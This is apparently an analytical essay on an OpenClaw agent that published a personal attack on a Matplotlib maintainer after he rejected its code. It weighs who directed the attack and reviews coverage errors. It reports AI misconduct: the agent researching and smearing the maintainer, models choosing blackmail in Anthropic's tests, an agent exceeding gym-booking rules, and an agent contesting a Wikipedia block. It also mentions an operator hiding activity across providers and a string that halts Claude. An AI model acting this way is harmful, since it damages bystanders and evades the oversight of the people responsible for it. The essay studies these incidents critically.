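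Even this test measures only what triggers a post. Li points out that an operator may have an agent publish promotional material at perfectly regular intervals. Li also left replies out of the calculation because their timing depends on other people. Much of Rathbun's GitHub activity consisted of replies. When Shambaugh tried to plot that activity by time of day, he thought the result mostly reflected when American users were awake.

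### The operator's account

The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, so whoever wrote it controlled the site. The statement doesn't read like the agent's posts. Shambaugh noticed spelling mistakes, a more wandering argument and curly apostrophes where the agent had always used straight ones. The apostrophes suggest that someone wrote the statement in a word processor and pasted it in.

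According to the statement, Rathbun's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. It ran on a virtual machine (a simulated computer, isolated from the operator's own files) with its own accounts. The operator kept switching between language models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator gave little day-to-day guidance, and when the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

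The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh and denied reviewing the post before it went up. (One line of the denial, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator almost certainly left out a "not", since the rest of the statement makes no sense otherwise.) The second denial fits the operator's normal routine of reading posts only after publication, since the operator had asked for a blog to follow the agent's work there instead of receiving messages.

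If this account is true, the agent wrote the attack without being instructed to, and nobody read it in advance. But by the same account, the operator chose not to supervise the agent. It had been bringing comments to the operator, who told it to stop asking. That is very different from an agent escaping its operator's control.

There are good reasons not to rely on the operator's account. An anonymous operator risks little by lying, and would probably deny ordering the attack whether or not they had. The statement includes some embarrassing admissions, which normally make an account more believable, but they may not here, because someone who had ordered a public smear would rather seem careless than malicious. The operator also let the agent run for six days after the attack and never explained why. The apology, which The Decoder quotes, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed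 you, I apologize."

The operator claimed to have responded to the negative feedback only with "you should act more professional". But in a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes in his third post, the agent said its operator had also told it to "work out issues with maintainers" and to "not waste tokens arguing". Either the operator gave more guidance than they admitted, or the model made some of it up. The comment is muddled, since in it the agent also seems to claim that it deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised readers not to rely on it much. Yet in his fourth post he counts the agent's comments that guidance came only after the incident as evidence that the agent wasn't instructed to attack. If the comment is too confused to rely on, it shouldn't count as evidence for or against the operator.

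The messages between the operator and the agent and the history of changes to SOUL.md could settle most of the question. Shambaugh had publicly asked for the file's history before the operator came forward, but the operator supplied only a copy of the text. Because the operator switched between models, no AI company is likely to have a complete record either. The AI Incident Database lists both the deployer and the language model as unknown, and no reliable source appears to have identified either.

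### Who wrote "Don't stand down"

Rathbun's SOUL.md is less than a page long. It opens by describing the agent as important and "a scientific programming God", then lists blunt rules. Besides the lines about strong opinions, calling things out and not standing down, there are rules to try to solve problems before asking for help, keep answers short, swear when it suits the occasion, be funny and champion free speech. The file prohibits only being "an asshole" and leaking private information, and everything else is "fair game".

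Many of these lines are sharper versions of lines in the standard file. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, in a copy from May 2026, tells agents to "have opinions", to be resourceful before asking, and to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. The template's wording may have been different in February, but Rathbun's file contains no such caution, which is probably the most important omission for this case.

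The file partly explains the attack. Publicly accusing someone of prejudice fits its rules about calling things out and refusing to stand down. But the 1,100-word post ignored its rule about brevity, and the personal attack broke its rule against being an asshole. A reader called Évelyne, commenting under Shambaugh's fourth post, thought the hit piece departed too far from the agent's usual tone and suspected that a human was role-playing through the agent. That is possible, but the agent's situation had also changed. Its earlier posts were about code, while this one responded to a rejection whose stated reason was that the agent was an AI.

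If the operator wrote the combative lines, a human had told the agent in general terms to pick fights, though not this one; if the agent wrote them, its behaviour had drifted away from anything a human had requested. In a passage quoted by a Hacker News commenter, the operator claimed not to know which model had "introduced or modified" lines such as "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and assumed that the changes dated from the agent's early days on Moltbook.

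Drift of this kind is technically possible. An agent that joins Moltbook regularly fetches instructions from the site, follows them and reads other agents' posts. Both the instructions and the posts can influence how it edits its SOUL.md, and since every later session starts from the edited file, a small change can lead to further ones. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, the owner of another agent describes finding that its SOUL.md contained the stock text and a short added section on things the agent had learned. That change was much milder than the ones in Rathbun's file.

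The spelling in Rathbun's file suggests that a person wrote at least some of it. Language models rarely write "Your a scientific programming God!" or misspell "amendment". The operator suggested that a model had introduced or modified two of the lines. One of them, the free-speech rule, contains the misspelled "amendment", so a person probably wrote at least part of it. The other, "Don't stand down", contains no such clue. Under another rule in the file, the agent must inform its user of any change to the file, so if the agent had rewritten it and followed this rule, the operator should have received a message.

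The agent published its own copy of the file, which matches the operator's version but lacks the last few lines. The operator could post to the same blog, which weakens this confirmation.

### Whether the agent had goals of its own

The claim that the agent set its own goals has the least support. The operator gave it the task of getting fixes into scientific software, and the attack was a reaction to an obstacle in that task. The agent may have chosen this method without being told to, but that would not show that it set its own goals.

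The best evidence for a new aim is the agent's plan to document future incidents and "build a case for AI contributor rights". Neither the operator's statement nor the soul file mentions such a campaign. But the plan was a single line in a list of next steps, and the agent apologized within hours. A language model that has just written an essay about discrimination is quite likely to end it with a call for rights, whether or not it goes on to pursue them.

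If the agent did write "Don't stand down" itself, that would be a stronger case of acting on its own, because it would have changed the standing instructions that shaped its later conduct. Even then, it would have been acting on the file's closing instruction, which is to update the file as it learns who it is.

OpenClaw's own instructions can be read as evidence that the agent did not act on its own. A sample OpenClaw prompt in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, includes the sentence "You have no independent goals" and forbids the model to manipulate anyone to expand its access. The sample dates from October 2026, and the February version of OpenClaw may not have had these lines. Even if it did, they wouldn't prove much about Rathbun, since an agent that broke the rule against being an asshole could have broken these rules too.

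A Hacker News commenter objected to calling the agent "misaligned", the usual term for an AI system whose aims conflict with what people want. The commenter argued that calling out hypocrisy and discrimination is a human value that AI companies train into their models, and that the agent acted on it after badly misreading why Shambaugh had closed the request. On this view, the remedy is an agent that makes fewer factual mistakes. This usefully corrects the idea that the agent had alien purposes, but it explains only part of what happened. Someone who sincerely believed Shambaugh was prejudiced could still have asked for an explanation before publishing theories about a stranger's insecurity.

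### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh's confidence changed as the evidence came in. In his first post, he thought that "more than likely" no human had told the agent to attack. In his third, when he had the activity record, he called it "still unclear" whether the operator had directed the attack. After the operator's statement, he estimated the probability of three scenarios. These estimates are his judgement, not the result of a calculation, but he lists the evidence behind each.

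| Shambaugh's scenario | His odds | Did a model write the text? | Did a human ask for the attack? | Did a human read it first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instruction or review | 75% | Yes | No | No |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it happening and approved it | 20% | Yes | Yes, or only approved it | Possibly |
| A human posed as an agent | 5% | Possibly, in a chat session | Yes | Almost certainly |

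By his own estimates, Shambaugh is at least 95% confident that a model wrote the hit piece and at least 75% confident that nobody asked for it. He doesn't estimate how likely it is that the agent set its own goals. He considers two versions of the scenario in which nobody asked for the piece. In one, the operator wrote a combative soul file, and in the other, the agent became combative by editing itself. He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two.

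The 5% looks about right and may be too high. To support it, Shambaugh cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook, although he adds that it might refer to people prompting their agents. The estimate comes from a study by Li, who found that 54.8% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts posted at irregular times, and interpreted this as a sign of human influence. The figure is a share of agents rather than activity, and it doesn't measure how many people posed as bots. If it supports any of Shambaugh's scenarios, it supports the one in which an operator steers a real agent.

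It's harder to choose between an uninstructed attack and an ordered one. Much of Shambaugh's evidence for the 75% scenario, including the long period of activity, the machine-like prose and the use of command-line tools, shows only that an agent was at work, which would be true in either case. He also argues that the agent's apology and its failure to attack anyone else don't fit an operator who was trolling. But the apology may have followed the operator's message about being more professional. A Hacker News commenter also claimed that the agent more or less apologized after they told it to. If so, strangers could steer the agent too, although there is no sign that one prompted the attack.

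The hit piece stayed online after the apology, which Shambaugh also takes as a sign that no operator was present. This is somewhat at odds with his own view that the operator probably kept a loose eye on the agent and was too interested in the experiment to stop it.

The evidence for a profit motive is also weak. Someone created a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun, but only an hour or two after the story became popular on Hacker News, and Shambaugh thinks opportunists were probably responsible.

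The best argument that nobody ordered the attack is that it can be explained without an order. The agent already had a blog, a standing instruction to answer comments by itself and a file that encouraged it to push back. An operator also couldn't easily have foreseen that a quarrel over a few microseconds would make international news. An uninstructed attack is therefore more likely, but the evidence doesn't rule out putting the chance of an order at a third instead of a fifth. Reports that stated the agent's independence as a fact went further than Shambaugh did.

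### Whether the answer matters

Shambaugh argues that people worry too much about whether the agent acted on its own. If a human ordered the attack, then anyone can now produce targeted harassment cheaply and with little risk of being traced. If no human did, then software attacked a person who stood in its way. "Both are possible, neither is good news," he wrote in his third post. In the fourth, he added that if an agent can start behaving this way by accident, someone could easily make it happen on purpose.

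This is convincing from the point of view of the person under attack, who faces the same accusations, search results and difficulty in finding out who is responsible whether the agent acted on its own or someone directed it. In November 2026, Matias (2026) was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, linked to Shambaugh's first post, and predicted that both "unintentional & directed harassment" would become more common.

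But the two kinds call for different precautions. A rule that a human must approve every public post would probably have stopped an uninstructed attack on Shambaugh, unless the operator had approved it. The rule would do nothing against an operator who wanted the attack. Being able to trace an agent to its owner would help more in that case. The operator would also deserve more blame for ordering a smear than for failing to prevent one.

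Whether the agent acted on its own matters most for what the case shows about AI. If the operator ordered the attack, the case mainly shows that a model wrote and published a smear on request. If nobody ordered it, a model with a rude but not malicious personality file researched a stranger and attacked his character after a routine setback. Shambaugh's summary presents the incident as the first known case of "misaligned AI behavior" outside a laboratory, which depends largely on nobody having ordered the attack. Stuart Russell's use of the story relied on the same assumption.

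Shambaugh concedes that the agent's degree of autonomy is interesting for safety researchers, but thinks it makes no difference to everyone else. However, it also mattered to the many newspaper readers who read the story as news about how AI behaves. Even if nobody told the agent to attack, it would be hard to generalize from the incident. Researchers can't repeat it without knowing which model was running that night. And by Shambaugh's account, OpenClaw and similar software were already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, so a single known attack gives little idea of how often an agent would do the same without instructions.

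## Harassment, blackmail and who answers for an agent

Several reports treated the attack on Shambaugh mainly as a warning of what agents might do to other people. Shambaugh encouraged this reading. He wrote in the summary of his first post that the case raises "serious concerns" about agents "executing blackmail threats". His later posts warn of harassment and defamation, though the hit piece fits some of these three terms much better than others.

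### What the post amounted to

Harassment is hostile conduct, usually repeated, that is aimed at a particular person and frightens or distresses them. Defamation is a false statement of fact, made to other people, that damages someone's reputation. Lawyers call it libel in writing and slander in speech. Blackmail is a demand backed by a threat, typically to reveal something damaging unless the victim pays or obeys.

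The post was not blackmail. A blackmailer offers silence in return for something, but the agent published everything at once and never offered to take the post down if Matplotlib accepted its code. The closest it came to a threat was a plan in its work log to document future incidents, but it did not present that plan to Shambaugh as an ultimatum.

The Hard Fork podcast used "slandered" in an episode title, and The Decoder used "defamed" in a headline. Shambaugh wrote of a "defamatory rant" in his third post. But he told Weiss in a 9 March interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he did not think the agent's post was libelous. He said the untrue parts did his reputation no serious harm and some of the damaging parts were technically true. He had turned away a contributor for belonging to a certain class, which would be bad if the contributor were a person.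 The speculation about his insecurity is also hard to prove false, and American courts often treat such remarks as opinion.

"Harassment" fits better, but only partly. The agent searched for information about a stranger and used it against him where his colleagues would see it. But the attack lasted one day, and Shambaugh told Weiss he was "never fearful" and that it "didn't bother me personally". The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* added the term "doxxing", which means publishing someone's private details. Shambaugh's phrase was "personal information gathering", and he doesn't say the agent published anything private.

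### Shambaugh's argument

The harm to Shambaugh was small, so his warning depends on what could happen to others. In his second post, he argues that one malicious person used to be able to ruin a few lives at a time, but that one person with a hundred agents could affect thousands. Agents can quickly research a target and turn the findings into a story, but answering the story is still slow. He cites the "bullshit asymmetry principle", the observation that refuting a false claim takes far more effort than making it.

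People worried about the scale of AI-assisted abuse well before OpenClaw. Hinduja (2023), in *Thinking Through Generative AI Harms Among Users on Online Platforms*, warned that AI-run accounts could like, share and comment on humans' hateful posts in large numbers, spreading them further. An agent like MJ Rathbun also researches the individual it targets.

Shambaugh also points out that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece if asked on their own websites, while this agent wrote it readily. However, a commercial model may have written the post, since the operator later said that the agent had run on models from several providers. A reader called ag, commenting under the second post, also noted that nobody would need to ask for a hit piece. A request for an emotional response to discrimination might produce the same text without being refused.

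The second step, that nobody can trace the attacker, is overstated. Shambaugh claimed "zero traceability" in February, but his later phrase, "hard to trace", is more accurate. In the March interview he described a possible route: a court could order GitHub to hand over the account's email address, then order the email provider to identify its owner. He had also found clues to the operator's location, which he kept private to avoid a witch hunt. Even when tracing works, a lawsuit can take years, while a post can spread within hours.

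Next, Shambaugh imagines a future employer asking ChatGPT to review his application. The chatbot finds the hit piece, sides with "a fellow AI" and reports that he is a prejudiced hypocrite. This is speculation, and a chatbot that searched for his name now would probably also find his own account and the news coverage. But the quotations that an AI tool invented for Ars Technica show that such tools can add falsehoods to the public record about him, although these did not make him look bad.

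Shambaugh did try something close to a test. In his third post, he reports asking several chatbots to research his situation and finding that their safety filters often ended the chat. He took this as self-regulation by the AI companies. Two readers suggested that Claude stopped instead because people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of text that makes it stop responding. If they were right, Claude's failure to respond is not evidence of how it would treat the accusations.

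The last step is that most targets will be less prepared than Shambaugh, who wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready." This step is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on a forecast about technology. Shambaugh knew from the start that he was probably dealing with an agent and not an obsessive person who might hurt him. He had already removed his details from data brokers (companies that sell personal information) and frozen his credit reports, and he had hours free that day to write a reply. He was also lucky that the agent's website identified it as an agent.

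He then turns to blackmail. An agent might connect a person's accounts through a reused username, discover an affair and demand $10,000 in bitcoin. It might also invent the affair and attach a fake picture, so innocent people could be blackmailed too. This crime is plausible, but MJ Rathbun did nothing like it. The culprit is more likely to be a human criminal who orders agents to do it, and that danger would exist even if no agent ever attacked anyone without instructions.

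### The quarter of commenters who sided with the agent

Shambaugh wrote that the hit piece "has been effective", citing his estimate that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side. Those comments appeared mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's post. He made the estimate within days of the attack and didn't give a tally, list the websites or explain how he decided which comments took a side.

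A commenter under the same post, which introduced itself as an OpenClaw agent called Ember, soon made the estimate sound firmer than it was by calling it "the 25% persuasion rate". Measuring persuasion would require knowing what readers thought before they saw the post, and including the many who never comment.

Shambaugh's impression is still reasonable evidence that some people believed the agent, but the attack did not pressure Matplotlib into reopening the request.

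### The comparison with Anthropic's blackmail tests

In his first post, Shambaugh connects his case to experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails. The model learned from them that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers encouraged the model to think about the long-term consequences of its actions, and had built the scenario so that it could either accept being replaced or try blackmail.

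Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in scenarios of this kind. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, most models would cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die. Anthropic called that version "extremely contrived" and cautioned that real deployments usually offer "much more nuanced alternatives" than a choice between failure and harm.

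MJ Rathbun had such alternatives, including asking for an explanation or moving on to another project. Nobody was threatening to replace it, and it knew no secret about Shambaugh. His case is therefore better evidence of what an agent may do when it has an easy way out than the tests are. But it is much weaker evidence about blackmail, since none took place, and about causes, which Anthropic was able to study by putting many models through the same scenario.

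After describing the tests, Shambaugh wrote that "this is no longer a theoretical threat". Anthropic's researchers had asked what happens when agents with access to information "face obstacles to their goals". In this case an agent attacked the person who was the obstacle, though the attack was not blackmail.

The blackmail result is out of date for Anthropic's models. *Teaching Claude why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has avoided blackmail completely in this test. Anthropic believes that the behaviour came mostly from the models' initial training on text, and that later safety training failed to remove it because that training was mostly chat without tools. This supports Shambaugh's contrast between chatbots and agents better than his own example does, because it gives a reason why a model might be polite in a chat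 window and behave worse as an agent.

A perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't show that a model would treat a maintainer decently, because the test is set in a fictional company's inbox, which is very different from a dispute over a rejected pull request. When Anthropic trained a model on situations very like the tests, its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Adding the model's ethical reasoning to the training examples brought the rate down to 3%. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

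### Missing guardrails and a dog off the leash

In her New York Times column, Spiers used the case to argue that the industry releases agents without adequate guardrails. She wrote that agents behave unexpectedly because they don't understand context or how to handle conflicting instructions. Her example is HAL 9000, the computer in the "Space Odyssey" series, which is ordered both to tell the truth and to hide information from the astronauts, and resolves the conflict by killing them. Earlier networks of propaganda bots were easier to contain because most platforms and AI models limited what the bots could do, and getting around those limits took skilled human work. OpenClaw lets people without much expertise run an agent with far fewer restrictions.

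Spiers calls the rush to release such tools an instance of the "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for accepting practices that should be unacceptable, because nothing bad has happened yet. In a note in the newsletter version of her piece, Spiers gives the *Challenger* space shuttle as the best-known example. The O-rings that sealed its booster rockets had a known flaw "but worked– until they didn't".

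The idea fits OpenClaw only loosely, because the software was about three months old and had run for too little time without anything going wrong for anyone to rely on that record. It fits the operator better because, by their own account, they had got used to letting the agent post unchecked, and they left it running for six days after something bad had happened.

Spiers wrote in her column that agents are harder to predict and contain when they "become angry". Her later note that bots have no emotions contradicts that sentence but not the rest of the column. A rule that a person must approve public posts would work whether the agent was angry or only producing angry text. The column is less clear about which guardrails Spiers wants and who should build them. Another of her notes calls the harm a "negative externality", meaning that neither the AI companies nor the people who use AI bear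 it.

In an MIT Technology Review article on AI harassment, the philosopher Seth Lazar likened running such an agent to walking a dog off the leash. The comparison is useful because it makes the agent's state of mind irrelevant. If a dog bites someone, the owner has to answer for it even without having ordered the bite. The comparison also implies that how much freedom a dog gets should depend on how well the owner knows it. MJ Rathbun's operator kept changing the model underneath the agent, so they had little basis for trusting its behavior. But the comparison leaves out the hardest practical problem in this case, which is that an agent's operator can be anonymous and anywhere, while a dog's owner is usually nearby.

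### Who should answer for the agent

Undark's 5 March 2026 opinion piece *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* opens with Shambaugh's case and asks who takes responsibility when agents cause harm. The main candidates are the operator, the maker of the agent software, the maker of the language model and the platform that hosts the results.

The operator is the obvious person to hold responsible, because they gave the agent its task, accounts and blog, and could have insisted on reading its posts first. In practice, though, nobody can hold an operator to account if they can't find them. MJ Rathbun raised another objection in a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes, saying that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. This is wrong, because an operator can also take away the agent's accounts or switch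 it off, which is more power than any employer has. MJ Rathbun also argued that a boss who corrects an employee only afterwards bears *less* responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand, although most people would say the reverse.

OpenClaw's developers decide what an agent may do without asking. A reader called Nenad N, commenting under Shambaugh's fourth post, argued that MJ Rathbun's whole safety layer was its soul file, with "nothing underneath it". A model can ignore an instruction in a text file, as this one ignored the rule about brevity, but it cannot as easily bypass software that blocks publishing without approval. However, OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can remove that requirement. The security writer Dania Durnas, whom Shambaugh quotes, adds that making OpenClaw safe means stripping its capabilities, because it is "only useful when it's dangerous". These objections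 are strong for malicious operators but weaker for careless ones, who often keep the default settings. This operator's agent did not have the standard soul file, though, so a default setting might not have lasted either.

Others look to the companies that make the models. In PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that companies building agents need to watch very carefully what those agents do. He was talking about agents that OpenAI itself had let loose, which it could watch. But no single provider saw all of MJ Rathbun's work, and nobody watches an open model on a private computer. Asking models to refuse to write all public complaints about discrimination would also fail people with real grievances. Such a complaint is legitimate speech when a person makes it, as Shambaugh told Weiss.

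GitHub hosted the pull request, the comment and the blog, and it holds the account's records, so it was well placed to remove the post or help trace its source. Shambaugh wants laws that require agents to identify themselves, link them to their owners, and oblige platforms to enforce the rules. Such rules work best on agents that disclose that they are agents. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes a suspected agent that edited Wikipedia in March through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Removing an agent's work can also destroy evidence, and Shambaugh asked GitHub to leave the account up.

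He told Weiss that guardrails have to exist at "every level" and that nobody has yet settled who is responsible. In this case, most of the responsibility seems to belong to the operator, who chose to let the agent publish posts without checking them. The software's developers and GitHub share some of it, to the extent that an approval step or an ownership check would have been practical. It's impossible to say how much belongs to a model maker without knowing which model wrote the post.

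### Testing "first of its kind"

Shambaugh's summary calls the incident a "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild", meaning outside a laboratory. Taken literally, this is too broad. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026, found by searching more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X. The paper defines scheming as secretly pursuing goals that users or developers don't share. Some systems lied to users or bypassed safeguards, and coding agents deleted important files. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold over the period, though none was catastrophic.

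AI-assisted attacks on named people also predated the incident. In *Generative AI-powered threats and harassment are becoming more traumatising*, Hsu (2025) reported that the activist Caitlin Roper had received realistic AI-made pictures of herself hanged and burning. These threats were far more frightening than anything MJ Rathbun published. But the AI was a tool for making them and did not choose the target.

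Later in the same post, Shambaugh says more carefully that he doesn't know of an earlier case in "this category". He may well be right if the category is agents that, apparently without instruction, research and publicly attack someone who got in their way. The AI Incident Database lists only one similar incident chosen by its editors, the Ars Technica retraction, which resulted from this case. But such databases rely heavily on news stories. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that this favours incidents that are novel, emotive or centred on a person, and Shambaugh's was all three. A similar attack on someone without a blog or a following might have gone unrecorded.

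The most similar later case began within a month, in early March, when an OpenClaw agent using Claude started writing Wikipedia articles under the name TomWikiAssist. Volunteers noticed the AI-written text, and the agent admitted it was an AI. An editor then posted a string of text that stops Claude from responding, and another blocked the account. Days later the agent returned to its discussion page, the only Wikipedia page it could still edit. When an editor tried the string again, it had no effect. The agent accused the editor of harassment and of using a slur, "clanker", and asked others to file a formal complaint because it could not do so itself. After it lost access to that page too, it complained on its own blog.

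Again, an agent broke a volunteer project's rule against AI contributions and presented enforcement of the rule as mistreatment. This attack was milder. According to The Wikipedian, the agent's blog called the block itself "fair" but portrayed the editors who questioned the agent as hostile. The agent also appears to have shown more restraint beforehand. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), which links the two cases, mentions that the agent had a rule to wait 48 hours before posting, and followed it.

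Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* identifies the operator in this case as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent, who thought Wikipedia lacked important material that his agent could add. Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* adds that Jacobs said he might have suggested that the agent write about the episode. The accused editor also found evidence that Jacobs had changed the agent's code between the two uses of the string. The complaints are therefore a doubtful second example of an agent attacking someone without being told to.

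Two incidents from August 2026 resemble the case in other ways. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes an assistant whose owner had asked it to book a gym class. It booked classes weeks further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another person from the waiting list, so that its owner moved up a place. Like Shambaugh, that person was in the way of a trivial task, but the agent did not attack their reputation. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes an agent called Kudzu that emailed the news site 404 Media to dispute an article. Its operator had told it to earn money, and it had earned none after $147.17 of computing costs. Koebler found the message long and senseless, and treats such agents as more of a nuisance than a threat.

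| Case | Did it target a person? | Was someone in its way? | What is known of human instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to Caitlin Roper, 2025 | Yes, with violent images | No | AI served as a tool for making the images |
| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | Yes, by name | Yes | The operator denies ordering the attack |
| TomWikiAssist, March 2026 | Yes, Wikipedia editors | Yes | The operator may have suggested writing about the episode |
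| Gym booking, August 2026 | No, but one person lost a place | Yes | The owner asked for a class |
| Kudzu, August 2026 | It disputed an article | No | The operator told it to earn money |

Catalogues of misbehaving agents mostly record incidents other than harassment. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions, drawn from METR's own evaluations and AI companies' disclosures. That definition can exclude an attack on a third party if the user doesn't mind it. In November 2026, Matias was still asking online whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment.

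None of the later cases involves blackmail, and none resembles Shambaugh's thousand victims. This is weak evidence that agents don't blackmail people, because victims of blackmail have good reason to keep quiet. The absence of such cases does lend some support to Deselaers's objection, in *Forget future existential threats* (2026), that alarm about agents may distract from the abuse AI already makes possible, especially of women. The pictures sent to Roper, for example, required no autonomous agent.

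## False quotations and other errors in the coverage

Whether an agent took "revenge" is open to debate, but several reports got details wrong that anyone can check, such as what Shambaugh wrote, how long the agent had been running or how many people download Matplotlib. Some details were invented, with no basis in the record. Others were distorted versions of real details, for instance with a misplaced decimal point or a guess stated as a fact. Others were reasonable when written, but later evidence superseded them.

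### The Ars Technica article

Ars Technica, a technology news site owned by Condé Nast, published its article at 2:40 pm Eastern time on Friday 13 February. Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor, shared the byline. They presented several sentences as quotations from Shambaugh's blog, but he had never written them. Shambaugh had spoken to a number of journalists by then, but nobody from Ars had contacted him.

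One of the false quotations read, "AI agents can research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale." It continued with a warning that even inaccurate content could enter a "persistent public record". 404 Media found another, about the difficulty of telling human intent from machine output, which wasn't in Shambaugh's blog either. Both sound like things he might have said. His first post does contain similar wording about public records, but in a list of lessons by the agent, which he had copied to show readers what it was like. If the first quotation came from that list, Ars credited Shambaugh with an idea from the agent that had attacked him.

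Readers also noticed the false quotations, including some regulars on the Ars forum, according to Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. Ars took the article down at 4:22 pm, an hour and 42 minutes after publishing it. MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026) reproduces the notice that replaced it, in which Ars gave both times but explained only that the story "did not meet our standards". A staff member told the forum to expect more on Monday. One reader, commenting under Shambaugh's second post, had considered whether the quotations came from an earlier version of his post, but concluded that he had not edited it.

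Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, gave a fuller explanation in a note on Sunday 15 February. He wrote that the article had contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called this "a serious failure of our standards". Ars allows AI-generated material only as a clearly labeled demonstration. Fisher apologized to readers and to Shambaugh, and said that a review of recent work had found no other cases.

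The note didn't say who was responsible. MediaPost took this as a decision not to blame the staff and called the retraction "the honorable course". Aftermath thought Fisher had implicitly blamed the two authors by stressing how clear the rules were. It also objected to the deletion, since publications usually correct a faulty story and leave it up. Ars could probably have done that, because Shambaugh's real words were on a public website. Edwards later said he had asked his boss to pull the piece because he was too ill to fix it.

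### How the quotations got into the article

Edwards gave his account on the social network Bluesky the same Sunday, after management had told him to wait until Ars had commented. He had been ill with COVID all week, and on Friday he was working from bed with a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's post to a draft from the day before. He tried to extract exact passages for his outline with an experimental tool built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The tool did not process the post, which Edwards attributed to content rules, since the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes. He then quoted the paraphrase as Shambaugh's words without checking it against the blog.

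Before Edwards came forward, Shambaugh had guessed at a different cause: that the writers had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool to fetch quotations, or even to write the whole article, and that it had made up plausible sentences when it couldn't open his blog. The blog blocks AI tools from reading its pages, and he had spent part of the previous day trying to switch the block off.

AI Productivity's *Ars Technica Publishes Formal Newsroom AI Policy* (2026) begins with a note that the source article was "inaccessible during production" and that an accurate version was impossible without it. The item still gives a publication date for the policy and an opinion on why it matters.

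But Shambaugh's guess doesn't fit Edwards's account well. The false quotations came from ChatGPT, and if Edwards pasted the text into it, ChatGPT had no need to open the blog. The block might have stopped the first tool, and Edwards might have misunderstood why it failed, since he went to ChatGPT to find out. But he was the only person who saw what happened, and he had little reason to invent a version in which he used two AI tools and checked neither one's output. The block is therefore a possible contributing cause at most, though many readers will know it as the explanation because it is still in Shambaugh's post.

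Both versions involve the same weakness. A language model can reproduce a passage exactly or just as easily paraphrase it, and nothing in the output shows which it has done. The only safe check is to search for the sentence in the original. Aftermath pointed out that Shambaugh's post was only a couple of pages long.

Edwards called the sentences a paraphrase, while Fisher called them fabricated. Fisher's word better describes what Ars published, because readers expect quotation marks to contain the speaker's exact words. It's a less fair description of what Edwards did. Shambaugh wrote in his third post that the reporter "used AI to fabricate quotes", which suggests intent, but there is no evidence of any.

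Edwards also said that his co-author, Orland, had "no role in this error" and had trusted him to supply accurate quotations. Orland said that he had always followed the rule on AI material to the best of his knowledge at the time of publication. The two statements are consistent, and nobody seems to have disputed them. Edwards didn't say whether an editor had looked at the quotations before the article was published.

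A reader called Eike, commenting on Shambaugh's blog, thought it inconsistent that some of the software developers angry at Ars were telling each other not to bother reading the code that AI wrote for them. Matplotlib's rule avoids this inconsistency by requiring a person to understand any AI-written code and take responsibility for it. Ars failed to do roughly the same with its quotations.

### The reported dismissal

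On 27 February Aurich Lawson, the site's creative director, closed the comment thread about the affair. Lawson wrote that Ars had finished its review and taken "the appropriate internal steps", and that it did not comment on personnel decisions. By the next day, Edwards's biography on the site was in the past tense.

Harrison Dupré reported that Ars had fired Edwards in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, for the news site Futurism. She wrote that Futurism had confirmed the dismissal but did not say how. Neither Ars nor Condé Nast replied to her, and Edwards said he was unable to comment. Daring Fireball's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Benj Edwards* (2026) places the dismissal at the end of February, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, logged it in its database of AI incidents on 3 March. These later reports add little independent confirmation.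 The changed biography is better evidence because Ars controls that page, but it shows only that Edwards had left.

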